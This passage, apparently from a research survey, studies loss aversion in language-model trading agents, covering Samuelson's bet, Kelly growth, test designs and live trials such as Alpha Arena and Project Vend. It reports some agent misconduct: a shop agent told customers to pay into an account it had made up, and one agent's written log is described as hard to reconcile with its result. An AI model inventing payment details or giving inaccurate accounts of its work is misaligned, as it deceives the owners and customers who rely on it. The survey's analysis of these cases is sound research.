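Even a λ of 1.1 can be expensive if an agent judges each bet separately and most bets are only slightly favourable, as they often are in finance. For example, a share fund might rise by 1.05 per cent or fall by 1 per cent each day with equal probability. It would gain 0.025 per cent a day on average, or 6.25 per cent over 250 trading days, ignoring compounding. An agent with a λ of 1.1 that judged each day alone would never hold the fund, because it would need a possible rise of at least 1.1 per cent to accept a possible fall of 1 per cent. If it judged the whole year together, and the days were independent, it would hold the fund at any λ below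 about 2.6.

### A hundred chances to win $200 or lose $100

The bet that Samuelson's colleague refused shows how much difference grouping makes. Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, reports the colleague's explanation: he would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain, but he would take a hundred such bets. For an agent with a λ of 2.25 and a straight value function, one bet is worth

0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100 = −12.5

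and two bets judged together are worth

0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.25 × 200 = +37.5

The agent refuses one bet but accepts two. One win and one loss still leave a profit of $100, so the chance of ending with a loss falls from 50 to 25 per cent. An agent with this value function accepts a single bet if its λ is below 2, two bets if it is below 3, and three if it is below 5. The colleague told Samuelson that he would refuse two bets as well, so on this simple account his λ was at least 3.

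An agent that gets the offer on 100 separate occasions, and judges each one alone, refuses every time. Each bet is worth $50 on average, so it forgoes $5,000. The risk it avoids is tiny. With w wins, the total result of 100 bets is

200w − 100(100 − w) = 300w − 10,000

which is negative only if there are 33 wins or fewer. The expected number of wins is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and the binomial distribution gives the 1-in-2,300 chance of a loss that Rabin cites. In slightly more than half of those cases the loss would be exactly $100.

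This calculation assumes that the bets are independent. If they all depended on the same coin, 100 of them would amount to a single bet of $20,000 against $10,000, and repetition would not reduce the risk at all. Even a correlation of 0.1 between any two results would raise the standard deviation of the total from $1,500 to about $4,950, and the chance of an overall loss to roughly one in six. Shares tend to fall together, so an agent that buys a hundred different companies' shares on one day reduces its risk much less than the coin flips suggest.

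Samuelson thought his colleague should have asked for smaller bets instead of more: a hundred flips at $2 against $1. The chance of an overall loss is the same as for a hundred flips at $200 against $100, but the most he could lose is $100. That would satisfy someone whose caution comes from smoothly diminishing returns to wealth, because such a person accepts any favourable bet if it is small enough. It wouldn't help a loss-averse agent that judges each bet alone. At a λ of 2.25, it refuses $2 against $1 just as it refuses $200 against $100. Developers who want such an agent to take good bets should therefore have it judge them together rather than reduce the stakes.

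### When refusal is the better choice

An agent can have a good reason to refuse Samuelson's bet without being loss-averse. Suppose it follows the Kelly approach and maximises the expected logarithm of its balance, W, in order to get the fastest long-run growth. It accepts if

½ ln(W + 200) + ½ ln(W − 100) > ln W

Doubling both sides and removing the logarithms gives

(W + 200)(W − 100) > W²

100W > 20,000

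W > 200

An agent with less than $200 should refuse the bet. For example, a win multiplies a balance of $150 by 2.33 and a loss multiplies it by 0.33, so an agent that kept staking the same share of its money would have 78 per cent of its balance left after one win and one loss. With $400, a win multiplies the balance by 1.5 and a loss by 0.75, so the same approach would increase the balance by 12.5 per cent after one of each.

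The agent accepts any other even-chance bet to gain G or lose L if its balance W is greater than GL/(G − L). This means the gain must be more than W/(W − L) times the loss, so the agent looks loss-averse to anyone who doesn't know its balance.

| Balance | Smallest gain accepted for risking $100 | Apparent λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $101.01 | 1.01 |
| $1,000 | $111.11 | 1.11 |
| $300 | $150 | 1.50 |
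| $180 | $225 | 2.25 |

The goal of making money grow justifies being as loss-averse as Tversky and Kahneman's students only when a bet risks more than half of the money. It justifies almost no extra caution for a fund that risks 1 per cent at a time.

An agent should usually judge risks against the owner's total wealth, not just the account it can see. If an owner has $150 in a trading account and $50,000 elsewhere, an agent that protects the $150 as if it were everything the owner had will be far too careful. Developers can fix this by telling the agent what share of the owner's money it manages.

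A growth-maximising agent with $5,000 would have the opposite preferences to Samuelson's colleague. It would accept the single bet but refuse a binding commitment to all 100. Those bets could lose up to $10,000, and because the logarithm of zero wealth is minus infinity, the agent refuses any chance of losing everything, however small.

### A test that varies balance and reference point separately

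The two explanations predict different responses to an account's history, so researchers can distinguish them with four prompts. Each prompt offers the bet to win $200 or lose $100, and states the current balance and an earlier one that the agent might use as its reference point. The table assumes a λ of 2.25 for the loss-averse agents.

| Current balance | Earlier balance | Maximises expected value | Maximises growth | Loss-averse from earlier balance | Loss-averse from current balance |
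| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| $10,000 | $9,000 | Accept | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| $150 | $150 | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $150 | $1,000 | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |

A growth-maximising agent considers only its current balance, while an agent that measures losses from the earlier balance considers only how far it is from that reference point. If it is far enough above or below, winning and losing the bet both leave it on the same side of the reference point, so λ cancels out and the agent accepts. With these amounts, it refuses only when it is within $20 of the reference point.

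Samuelson anticipated part of this test in a footnote. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had defined a coward as someone who refuses a bet at two-to-one odds even when allowed to choose the side. Samuelson noted that such a person's utility function might have a corner at their current wealth, which later economists would call a kink at the reference point. He wrote that Ulam could avoid this problem by giving the person a dollar before offering the bet. This works only if the gift doesn't move the reference point.

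An agent that always declines gambles would also refuse all four times, so the last column of the table doesn't separate it from a loss-averse agent. A fifth prompt can distinguish the two by adding $100 to every result, making the choice one between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing. An agent that is only loss-averse now gambles, because it can't lose anything.

Most recent models would accept a bet to win $200 or lose $100 in any of these conditions unless their balance was very low, so a test for them needs a less generous bet. If the bet is to win $105 or lose $100, an agent with a λ of 1.1 refuses when its balance is within $50 of its reference point, and a growth-maximising agent refuses when its balance is below $2,100. Researchers could use current balances of $1,000 and $50,000, each paired with an earlier balance that is either the same or several hundred dollars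 different. They should also tell the agent that its owner has no other money, because otherwise the growth calculation won't apply.

### What would make the bias matter in practice

Loss aversion can have a serious effect only if the agent's λ is well above 1 with the prompt it uses on the job and the agent has real discretion over the decision. Model developers can't guarantee that λ will or won't be that high, because a persona prompt can raise the same model's λ from near 1 to 3.00, at which the agent in the first table would accept nothing.

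A language model that manages money often has less discretion than it appears to. If a fixed rule keeps 60 per cent of a portfolio in shares and the model only places the orders, its attitude to losses doesn't matter. The same is true if an optimiser chooses the trades, though loss aversion can still affect them if the model sets the optimiser's inputs, such as forecasts or the largest acceptable loss. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that the standard design for artificial agents, maximising the expected value of a stated objective, makes them risk-neutral with respect to that objective. An LLM agent that decides by writing out its reasons is not guaranteed to be risk-neutral.

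The other conditions determine how large the cost is. One is whether the agent sees purchase prices or running losses, though seeing them doesn't always increase the cost. As the earlier example of a $100 share showed, loss aversion measured from the purchase price matters only near that price. An agent that sees no purchase prices may measure from the current price instead, so any fall counts as a loss. Hiding the history could therefore make a loss-averse agent more reluctant to hold shares. Hiding it works better against loss chasing, which depends on an earlier balance, but agents that deal with taxes will usually need the purchase prices anyway.

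The number of decisions matters because the cost of each refusal adds up, and the clearest waste comes from refusing many small bets. With a λ of 1.1 and $100 at risk in each bet, 10,000 refusals cost at most $50,000. Refusing one very large bet could cost as much, but that refusal is more likely to be right, since the growth argument applies when a bet risks a big part of the owner's wealth.

When one model runs many accounts, loss aversion doesn't necessarily cost each account more on average, but the errors happen at the same time. If thousands of agents decide to sell after the same fall, they push the price down further and all sell for less. The error is also harder to spot, because comparing accounts won't reveal it when every agent behaves the same way. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since reasoning models from different developers made very similar choices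 in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

A counterparty that controls how a choice is presented can take advantage of a loss-averse agent. Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational?* discusses laptop warranties, which cost more than they pay out on average. Suppose a warranty covers a 5 per cent chance of an $800 repair, so it is worth $40. If the seller presents the fee as part of the laptop's price and the repair as a loss, an agent with a λ of 2.25 would pay up to $90. If the agent counted the fee as a loss too, it would pay no more than $40. At a price of $60, the agent would therefore buy the warranty only under the first presentation.

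A company whose agent bought this warranty for 100 laptops would spend $2,000 more than the repairs would cost on average. Stefánsson conjectures that most people would decline the warranty if they were buying 100 laptops at once. An agent that orders laptops one at a time never decides on all 100 warranties together, so the company's purchasing process can lead it to judge each warranty on its own, which makes the warranty attractive.

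Ordinary safeguards may not catch the error. Spending caps and loss limits only restrain agents that take too much risk, and a refused bet leaves no loss in the account for a reviewer to notice. Developers could have the agent record the offers it declines and flag any where the owner's wealth was far above GL/(G − L). This check would depend on estimates of G, L and the odds, so someone other than the agent should supply them where possible.

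### Stock and computing time

The same arithmetic applies to other resources, although what counts as a loss is less obvious. Suppose an agent orders cakes for a shop. Each cake costs $6, sells for $10 and is worthless the next day, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. An extra cake earns $4 if it sells and loses $6 if it doesn't, so it is worth ordering if its chance of selling is above 60 per cent.

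| How the agent judges each cake | Cakes ordered | Expected daily profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected profit only | 40 | $82.00 |
| Unsold cakes count 1.1 times | 38 | $81.70 |
| Unsold cakes count 2.25 times | 23 | $66.70 |
| Missed sales count 2.25 times | 60 | $63.00 |

In the second row, a λ of 1.1 again costs little when the options vary widely. The last two rows have the same λ, but the errors go in opposite directions because the reference points differ. An agent whose reference point is the money it has spent treats waste as the loss and orders too few cakes, while one whose reference point is serving every customer treats a missed sale as the loss and orders too many.

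Computing budgets work similarly. Suppose a research agent can run a test with an even chance of saving 15 hours of computing time or wasting 10. With a λ of 2.25, the agent refuses the test and gives up an average saving of 2.5 hours. If unused hours expire at the end of the month, the wasted hours may not be a real loss, and the refusal is even harder to justify. But if running out of hours would stop an important job, the agent should be cautious when few hours remain, for much the same reason that a growth-maximising agent protects a small balance.

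### Is loss aversion a mistake?

So far, this section has measured the cost in money, which assumes that money is all the owner wants. An owner who suffers from losses may be willing to give up some profit to avoid them. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, write that if gains and losses bring real pleasure and pain, it seems natural to count those feelings in a person's welfare. But they add that small changes in an experiment can make people reclassify the same result as a gain or a loss, which is strange if the feelings reflect something people care about deeply. People may also overestimate how long a loss will bother them, and so pay too much to avoid it.

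The argument over Samuelson's bet is partly about the same question. Samuelson proved that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that a series of them could lead to, she must also refuse the series. Stefánsson explains the reasoning by working backwards from the last of a hundred bets. She would refuse the hundredth bet whatever had happened before. Knowing this, she can treat the ninety-ninth as the last, so she refuses that too, and so on back to the first.

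Some economists conclude that refusing the single bet is irrational, while others, including Rabin, think the result discredits expected utility theory. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 2009) describes a similar split between those who call accepting the series a fallacy and those who think refusing it is wrong-headed.

Stefánsson defends the colleague by questioning a dominance principle that the proof needs in order to cover packages as well as sequences. Under this principle, if you would rather not add a second bet whether you had won or lost the first, you should prefer one bet to two. This considers each result of the first bet separately, but before the first toss, the second bet also offers a chance to make up for a loss on the first. Someone who cares about the overall chance of losing has a reason to value that, so she can consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. Stefánsson concludes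 that moderate risk aversion needn't be irrational.

That defence doesn't justify an agent's refusing the bet a hundred times. The agent judges each bet alone and never considers the package of a hundred, which the colleague wanted. Even if loss aversion is a legitimate preference, judging bets one at a time can be a mistake by the standards of the person who has that preference.

Some policies are good whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. Many German workers, for example, retire at exactly the official normal age, which seems to act as a reference point. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, find that with simple loss aversion, raising that age by a year improves welfare on either view. If loss aversion is a bias, the change offsets a tendency to retire too early. If it is a preference, people compare their years of retirement with a lower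 standard and feel better about them. The paper's 2026 version states the benefit more cautiously, for local increases in the age. The welfare effect of paying people to retire later, by contrast, depends on which view is right.

Reporting a client's results less often may also help whether loss aversion is a bias or a preference. If it is a bias, fewer reports should mean fewer needless sales, and if it is a preference, the client has fewer unpleasant moments. O'Donoghue and Sprenger describe a model by Pagel in which loss-averse people prefer not to look at their investments for long periods and will pay a manager to handle the investments for them. Asking such a client to approve every trade would defeat the purpose of hiring an agent, because the client would have to keep looking at the investments.

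### Whose attitude to losses should the agent apply?

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, compares AI agents with financial advisers, lawyers and others who act for clients. On a deferential view, the agent should adopt the client's attitude to risk. Another view requires a particular attitude, such as neutrality or strong caution, whatever the client thinks. A permissive view allows any reasonable attitude, including the developer's. Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference most plausible when an agent represents its user, for example by writing emails in the user's name. They are less sure that deference is right for an agent that is only a tool for getting results.

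Whether an adviser harms a client by ignoring her caution depends largely on why she dislikes risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and happens to win. If the client's caution was only a strategy for having enough money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has deprived her of something she values despite the profit. A developer who intends to correct clients' loss aversion assumes that their caution is only a strategy for having enough money.

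Thoma considers the choice facing a developer, whose single design decision settles how thousands of agents will behave. In her example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and she doesn't consider that irrational or immoral. But over 100 independent emergencies, the risky policy saves 150 people on average and is almost certain to save more than the 100 saved by the cautious one. The chance that it saves fewer is 1 in 2,300, the same as in Samuelson's case, because both outcomes require 33 successes or fewer. Thoma argues that only neutrality towards each risk is reasonable for the developer.

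This argument is weaker for personal savings. Suppose a company's agents take Samuelson's bet once for each of 100 customers. The bets are almost certain to make a profit overall, with an expected total of $5,000, but about 50 customers lose $100 each, and the winners don't compensate them. Thoma acknowledges that a risk-averse user wouldn't endorse a risk-neutral agent just because the total is good. The argument is much stronger for a pension fund that pools its members' results. It also works for a single client who faces many similar bets, and Thoma notes that frequent risks may call for risk neutrality from the individual's own point of view.

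European Union law already makes some of these distinctions. It requires firms that give personal investment advice or manage portfolios to ask about a client's risk tolerance and ability to bear losses. Risk tolerance is an attitude, and loss aversion is part of it. Ability to bear losses is close to the growth calculation, because it depends on how much of the client's wealth is at stake. An agent needs to know both, because a wealthy client may hate small losses, while someone with very little money may be far too comfortable with large ones.

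An agent can't assume that its client has a typical attitude to losses, so it has to ask. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues found large differences in how people weigh gains against losses, and evidence against everyone being loss-averse. For cases where the client's attitude is unknown, Thoma discusses the philosopher Lara Buchak's principle of using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. That seems sensible for a decision that could cost a client half their savings, but applying it separately to thousands of small trades would produce the cost that Samuelson's bet illustrates.

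Marks and Vollberg warn that an agent that simply maximises expected returns, ignoring its client's attitude to risk, will make bets that the client finds unacceptable. Recent models mostly make choices close to those that maximise expected value, so this may be a more common problem than excessive loss aversion.

Asking clients about their attitude to risk is difficult because people's answers are inconsistent. Clatterbuck and colleagues report that estimates of a person's attitude to risk vary with the method and the context, and that choices in hypothetical questions don't predict real ones well. Clients can also want incompatible things. Someone may dislike the monthly ups and downs of shares and also dread having too little at retirement, but avoiding the first risk increases the second. An agent can't follow both wishes, so it has to show the client the conflict.

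Another option is to help clients correct their own decisions. Aamodt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, registered a trial in which 294 investors would trade six assets over 14 rounds, either alone or with access to ChatGPT. Each asset has a fixed chance of rising, so one that has fallen repeatedly probably has a low chance, and keeping it is usually a mistake. The registry entry lists no results. Its sample-size calculation relies on earlier data in which investors had an average disposition effect just below zero, so if the new participants are similar, ChatGPT will have little bias to correct.

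For small, repeated decisions, an agent can often follow the client's wishes and still avoid the cost of loss aversion by asking about the combined result. Samuelson's colleague would have told it to refuse a single bet but accept a hundred of them. An agent that asked only about the first bet would have refused all hundred, which would have cost him $5,000 on average. The agent should instead describe the likely results over the period the client cares about, including the worst plausible ones, and agree with the client on a limit for the overall loss. Within that limit, it can treat small gains and losses equally. If the client understands the likely total and still wants to refuse, the agent should refuse, because the money is the client's.

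## Agents that have handled real money

In 2026, several American companies began letting customers' AI agents trade with real money. Some of these agents choose their own investments, so loss aversion could affect their results. But loss aversion is hard to detect from profits and losses alone. An agent may lose money because it forecasts badly, pays too much in fees or misuses a tool, and a loss-averse agent may still make money, but less than it could have.

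### What agents can do with customers' money

The broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents in May. According to Robinhood (2026), an agent can invest only the money in a separate account, but it can choose shares and place orders there without the customer approving each one. Customers get a notification of every trade, can watch the account's profit or loss, and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood does not supervise the agents, and customers bear any losses.

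The service began with shares only. Robinhood has since added options and round-the-clock trading, as Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* reports. By early July, according to The Information, customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, a small number for a company with 27.7 million customers.

A separate account limits what an agent can lose, but it may lead the agent to judge risks against that money alone instead of the customer's total wealth. Robinhood's agents can read the customer's other holdings with the company, so they have some of the information they need to avoid this.

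Robinhood also offers agents a virtual credit card. The customer sets a spending limit and decides whether to approve each purchase. In one of the company's examples, an agent buys a pair of trainers once the price falls below $300, so it has almost nothing to decide. Loss aversion could matter more with open-ended orders, where an agent might have to decide whether to buy a warranty.

Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the terms of five companies that offer trading agents: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. All five leave the customer with the risk of a bad investment decision, but they give the agent different amounts of freedom. Public's customers approve each agent before it starts. SoFi's service uses Composer, where AI generates an investment strategy and the customer has the final say on every trade. In such a service, loss aversion would affect the strategy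 the model proposes rather than its reaction to each price change.

FINRA, which oversees American brokers, said in its 2026 oversight report that autonomous agents need new forms of supervision, according to Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks*. Finder writes that regulators and Congress have been asking about agents that misread an instruction and act before anyone can stop them. These reported concerns don't include behavioural bias, which could lead an agent to turn down too many good investments even if it followed its instructions correctly under close supervision.

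### Six models with $10,000 each

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the first season of Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency. The models traded perpetual futures, which let a trader bet on a price rising or falling, and could use leverage, which multiplies the gains and losses on the money staked. Every two to three minutes, each model received new prices and its account details and could open, hold or close a position without human intervention.

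The season lasted just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

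Together, the models lost about 30 per cent of their $60,000. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63 per cent.

Poor forecasting is one likely cause. Nof1's founder said in Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* that language models don't handle series of numbers very well, and the models had little other information. Fees are another likely cause, because in early test runs the models traded too often and fees wiped out their small, quick profits. Nof1 responded by asking for fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage. These changes save on fees but make each bad forecast more expensive.

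Small, quick profits could also be a sign of the disposition effect, but only if the models held their losing positions longer, and Nof1 doesn't report whether they did. Nof1 then required every trade to have an exit plan with a profit target and a stop-loss, a price at which to sell if the trade goes badly. This makes the disposition effect harder to detect, because the plan settles many sales in advance. In test runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned its plans and closed trades early more often than the other models did. It would help to know whether it did this mainly with gains or with losses.

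### How little one trade reveals about λ

Nof1 published the details of one trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20-fold leverage. It set a target of $111,000, which would gain $1,844, and a stop-loss of $106,361, which would lose $1,032.

The possible gain was 1.8 times the possible loss, similar to the ratio that loss-averse people ask for in coin flips, but this wasn't a fifty-fifty bet. A price that moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, will usually reach the nearer level first. Here it would hit the stop-loss about 64 per cent of the time and the target about 36 per cent, so the trade would break even on average, before fees.

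Claude gave the trade a confidence score of 0.72. If that was its estimate of the chance of reaching the target first, the expected profit was

0.72 × 1,844 − 0.28 × 1,032 ≈ $1,039

and an agent with a straight value function would accept the trade at any λ below about 4.6. If Claude instead put the chance at 36 per cent, an agent with any loss aversion at all would have refused. The trade is therefore compatible with strong loss aversion or with none, depending on what the model expected. The score doesn't settle this, because Nof1 doesn't define it as a probability and found that the models' confidence seemed unrelated to their results.

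Claude then kept the position through 443 consecutive checks, even though it had a large unrealised profit for part of that time, until the price reached the target and the system closed the trade. This is one trade, chosen as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how Claude usually treats gains.

The contest was also too short to rank the models reliably. Nof1 saw the rankings change between runs and warns against naming a best trader from a single season.

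A later season, 1.5, moved to American shares. The podcast Limitless gives the total stake as $320,000. Finviz's *Elon Musk's Grok 4.20 Beats OpenAI, Google Models* reports that Grok 4.20 was the only model to make a profit, turning $10,000 into about $11,060, a figure taken from a post on X. The models traded in several modes, including "Max Leverage" and "Monk Mode". If Nof1 compared the same model across all of them, the results could help to separate the model's own habits from the effects of its instructions. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？*, a Chinese review of the contest from late November 2026, counts two seasons so far.

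### A model that its testers called loss-averse

One company has explicitly reported loss aversion in a live trial. LI.FI's *We let 5 LLMs trade crypto autonomously, and the result shocked us* is the company's own account of a week in which five models each traded $1,000 through its software. Each model could act every 30 minutes, within basic risk limits.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first. MiniMax M2.5 gained 3.81 per cent and GPT-5.4 gained 2.14 per cent. Grok 4.1 Fast finished between those two and made one purchase and one sale all week. Claude Opus 4.6 made 38 trades and lost 11.75 per cent.

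LI.FI says that GPT-5.4's psychology was "defined by loss aversion". The evidence is that the model never moved more than 45 per cent of its money out of stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, and that it sold its last holding at roughly the price it had paid. But the model might have kept most of its money in stablecoins because it disliked risk in general, saw few promising trades or was following the risk limits, and it might have sold its last holding because it was the last day of the competition. Grok traded even less, yet LI.FI praises its patience and impulse control. The two models may have been cautious for different reasons, but LI.FI ran no test that could distinguish those reasons.

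The account also blames Claude's loss on frequent trading. It calls the transaction costs punishing but doesn't give them, so we can't separate the effect of fees from that of bad choices of what to buy. LI.FI finds a "near-perfect negative correlation" between the number of trades and returns across the five models. With so few data points, Claude's result probably accounts for most of that correlation, and the model that traded least came only third.

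### Thousands of agents at once

A much larger trial, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,505 people each funded an agent with ether, a cryptocurrency. All the agents used the same Qwen model and traded 12 memecoins, highly speculative tokens usually based on jokes. Owners set preferences such as trade size and holding period, and could write a strategy, but only the agent could choose ordinary trades. The software capped the size of each trade and prevented the agent from withdrawing money.

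Most owners lost money. In a follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report that 16.2 per cent of the accounts made a profit and that the median account kept about 49 per cent of its value.

Fees alone could explain much of this loss. Each swap cost 2.3 per cent, so an agent that moved its whole balance into a token and back 15 times would lose half its money even if prices never changed. The agents averaged about 86 blockchain actions per account, though often with only part of the balance. The tokens were also very risky. Of the 82 agents that bought the token FEET during an early rush and still held it when the researchers checked, 89 per cent were losing money on it.

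The agents could have treated the purchase price as a reference point, because the prompt listed the average price paid for each token, the percentage gain or loss since then, and how long the agent had held it. But the prompt also told the agent when it could sell, for example after reaching a profit target or a stop-loss. If the agents sold winners and losers at different rates, these rules might be the reason.

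Before the launch, the developers also found two problems that an observer could easily mistake for loss aversion. In the first, agents saw market moves but declined to trade because of the fee. When the developers moved a one-sentence warning about the 2.3 per cent fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3 to 74 per cent. They later put the fee next to a description of typical daily price moves, and the share of decisions not to trade that were mainly about fees fell from 32.5 per cent to below 10.

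The second problem was heavy selling that looked like panic. The game periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated anyone who still held it. When the price of a token called DOGPANTS crashed, agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, even though holding could have paid more. The developers rewrote the prompt so that it explained the compensation before mentioning the price fall, and the share of money that agents invested later rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent. The agents seem to have misunderstood the payoff, although explaining the compensation first may also have changed how they framed the choice.

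### Losses in two later fleets

From June to August 2026, the same laboratory ran a second group of agents that traded perpetual futures. Most of the accounts were simulations with live prices, and only a small part of the trading used real money. By late July, the group had lost $217,000. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees explain about a third of the loss.

Leverage explains much more. The exchange, or its simulation, forcibly closes a leveraged position when its losses grow too large. This happened to 205 of 6,400 positions, and those 205 accounted for 74 per cent of the money lost on losing trades. Median leverage was five in both calm and volatile markets. Agents based their leverage mainly on a risk setting that the owner had chosen. Nothing else that Barton and colleagues measured, including recent profit or loss, affected position size as much. This suggests that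 loss chasing was not a major problem, though it could still have had a smaller effect.

Barton and colleagues also report that the agents captured very little of the profit available to them. About 43 per cent of positions had a gain of at least 3 per cent at some point within 24 hours, and nearly half of those ended in a loss. These figures don't establish whether the agents held winners for too long, which would be the reverse of the disposition effect, or sold them too early. The median holding time in a sample from August was only about two hours, so if the 24 hours run from the purchase, many of the gains may have come after the agent had sold. The best price of the day is also clear only afterwards.

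Selling automatically after a 2 per cent fall or a 4 per cent rise would have improved the agents' average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60 per cent of this comes from avoiding forced closures, so the improvement is mostly evidence of too much leverage rather than of a bias in when to sell.

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, studied four agents owned by their own company, Hygentra. The agents closed 2,627 positions between February and August, 18 per cent of them with real orders, and made an average of 0.05 per cent per trade after fees. The amount they risked stayed stable after losses, which is evidence against loss chasing.

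The company's controls may explain most of that. Each agent worked within a framework that set rules for stop-losses and targets and allowed at most five open positions. The median target was 2 to 2.5 times as far from the purchase price as the stop-loss, depending on the agent. As with Claude's bitcoin trade, that ratio isn't an estimate of λ, because it partly reflects the strategy the company assigned and because a more distant target is less likely to be reached.

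### A shop that sold below cost

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude models ran a small shop for the company's staff. The first, Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. The shop lost money, most sharply when the model bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

A loss-averse shopkeeper whose reference point was the purchase cost would resist selling below it. Selling below cost doesn't mean the model had a λ below 1, because it often quoted prices without research and may not have realised it was making a loss. It also gave in to customers who asked for discounts, gave some items away, and at one point told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

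The model also missed an easy profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the model only said it would keep the request in mind. Loss aversion is unlikely to explain this. If the most it could lose was the $15, even an agent with a λ of 2.25 would turn down the $85 profit only when it thought the customer had less than a 28 per cent chance of paying.

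In the second phase, newer models ran the shop, and weeks with a loss became rare. The inventory system now always displayed what the shop had paid for each item. This gave the model a clear reference point, but also the number it needed to set a profitable price. Anthropic added better research tools and a checklist for new orders around the same time, so the effect of showing the cost is unclear. The model still had to pay suppliers through a human.

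Anthropic also appointed a second Claude agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice.

The shop came closest to a coin-flip bet with a proposed onion contract. An engineer asked to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, and the chief executive proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if the January price was higher and receive it if the price was lower, so it would lose $60 at $0.80 a pound and gain $60 at $0.50.

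If the price was equally likely to move either way, an agent with a λ above 1 should have refused this contract or charged a fee for it. The agents were enthusiastic, and dropped the plan only when another employee told them that American law bans onion futures. This counts slightly against strong loss aversion. But the agents may not have recognised the contract as a gamble, since the chief executive's published message contains no estimate of what the shop might lose, and they were generally eager to say yes.

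### The $250,000 tip

In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip in cryptocurrency to a stranger on X but sent everything it had, worth about $250,000 by its own account. Finder reports that an OpenAI employee had built the agent days earlier, told it to "make no mistakes" and given it $50,000.

If the agent intended a small tip, its error came when it turned that intention into an amount to send. Finder instead presents the case as an agent misreading an instruction. A mistake with units, a balance or a tool could have produced the wrong amount, and Finder's account doesn't establish which did. Loss aversion would make an agent less willing to give away its money, so it can't be the cause. A limit on the size of each transfer, like the trade caps in DX Terminal Pro, would have prevented most of the loss whatever the cause.

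### What a trading record would need

To find loss aversion in an agent's trades, researchers would first need the price it paid for each holding and the full input the agent received at each decision. Without these records, they can't tell what the agent could have used as a reference point or whether its instructions specified when to sell.

They would also need the agent's forecast, stated as the chance of each outcome. For example, what the bitcoin trade implies about λ depends entirely on the odds Claude had in mind. A forecast the agent writes down may not be what determines its choice, but using it is better than guessing the odds.

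The record should include trades that the agent considered but didn't make, because loss aversion mostly appears as refusals, which a list of purchases leaves out. It should also include holdings that the agent hasn't sold. If an agent sells its winners and keeps all its losers, a list of closed positions will show only gains.

Failed orders can be just as important. In the LI.FI trial, 85 of MiniMax's 93 attempted trades failed, mostly because of technical problems when it tried to sell ether. It spent 14 hours trying to sell, but its completed trades alone make it look like a patient investor who held on to a winner. The written logs aren't a safe substitute for transaction data either. According to one log, MiniMax had sold everything for $1,019.70 with a day to go, which is hard to reconcile with a final gain of 3.81 per cent.

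The table compares the published accounts by these standards.

| Trial | Purchase prices | What the model saw | Forecasts | Decisions not to trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Yes | Market and account data, but not the system prompt | Confidence scores and price targets | Yes |
| LI.FI trial | A few examples | General description | None as probabilities | Counts and a few examples |
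| DX Terminal Pro | Trades are on a public blockchain | Prompt template and owners' settings | None as probabilities | Totals and rates |
| Hygentra | Trade-level data | Description of the set-up | Price targets | The data cover closed positions |
| Project Vend | A few examples | Partial description | None | A few examples |

Alpha Arena comes closest to testing loss aversion with real money, but even a complete record of one run would not isolate the effect of purchase price. An agent that bought at $100 and another that bought at $120 usually bought at different times and for different reasons, and they may have different instructions. Ouyang and Sui's simulation had the advantage of recording forecasts, but its agents' gains were still correlated with whether the share was overpriced.

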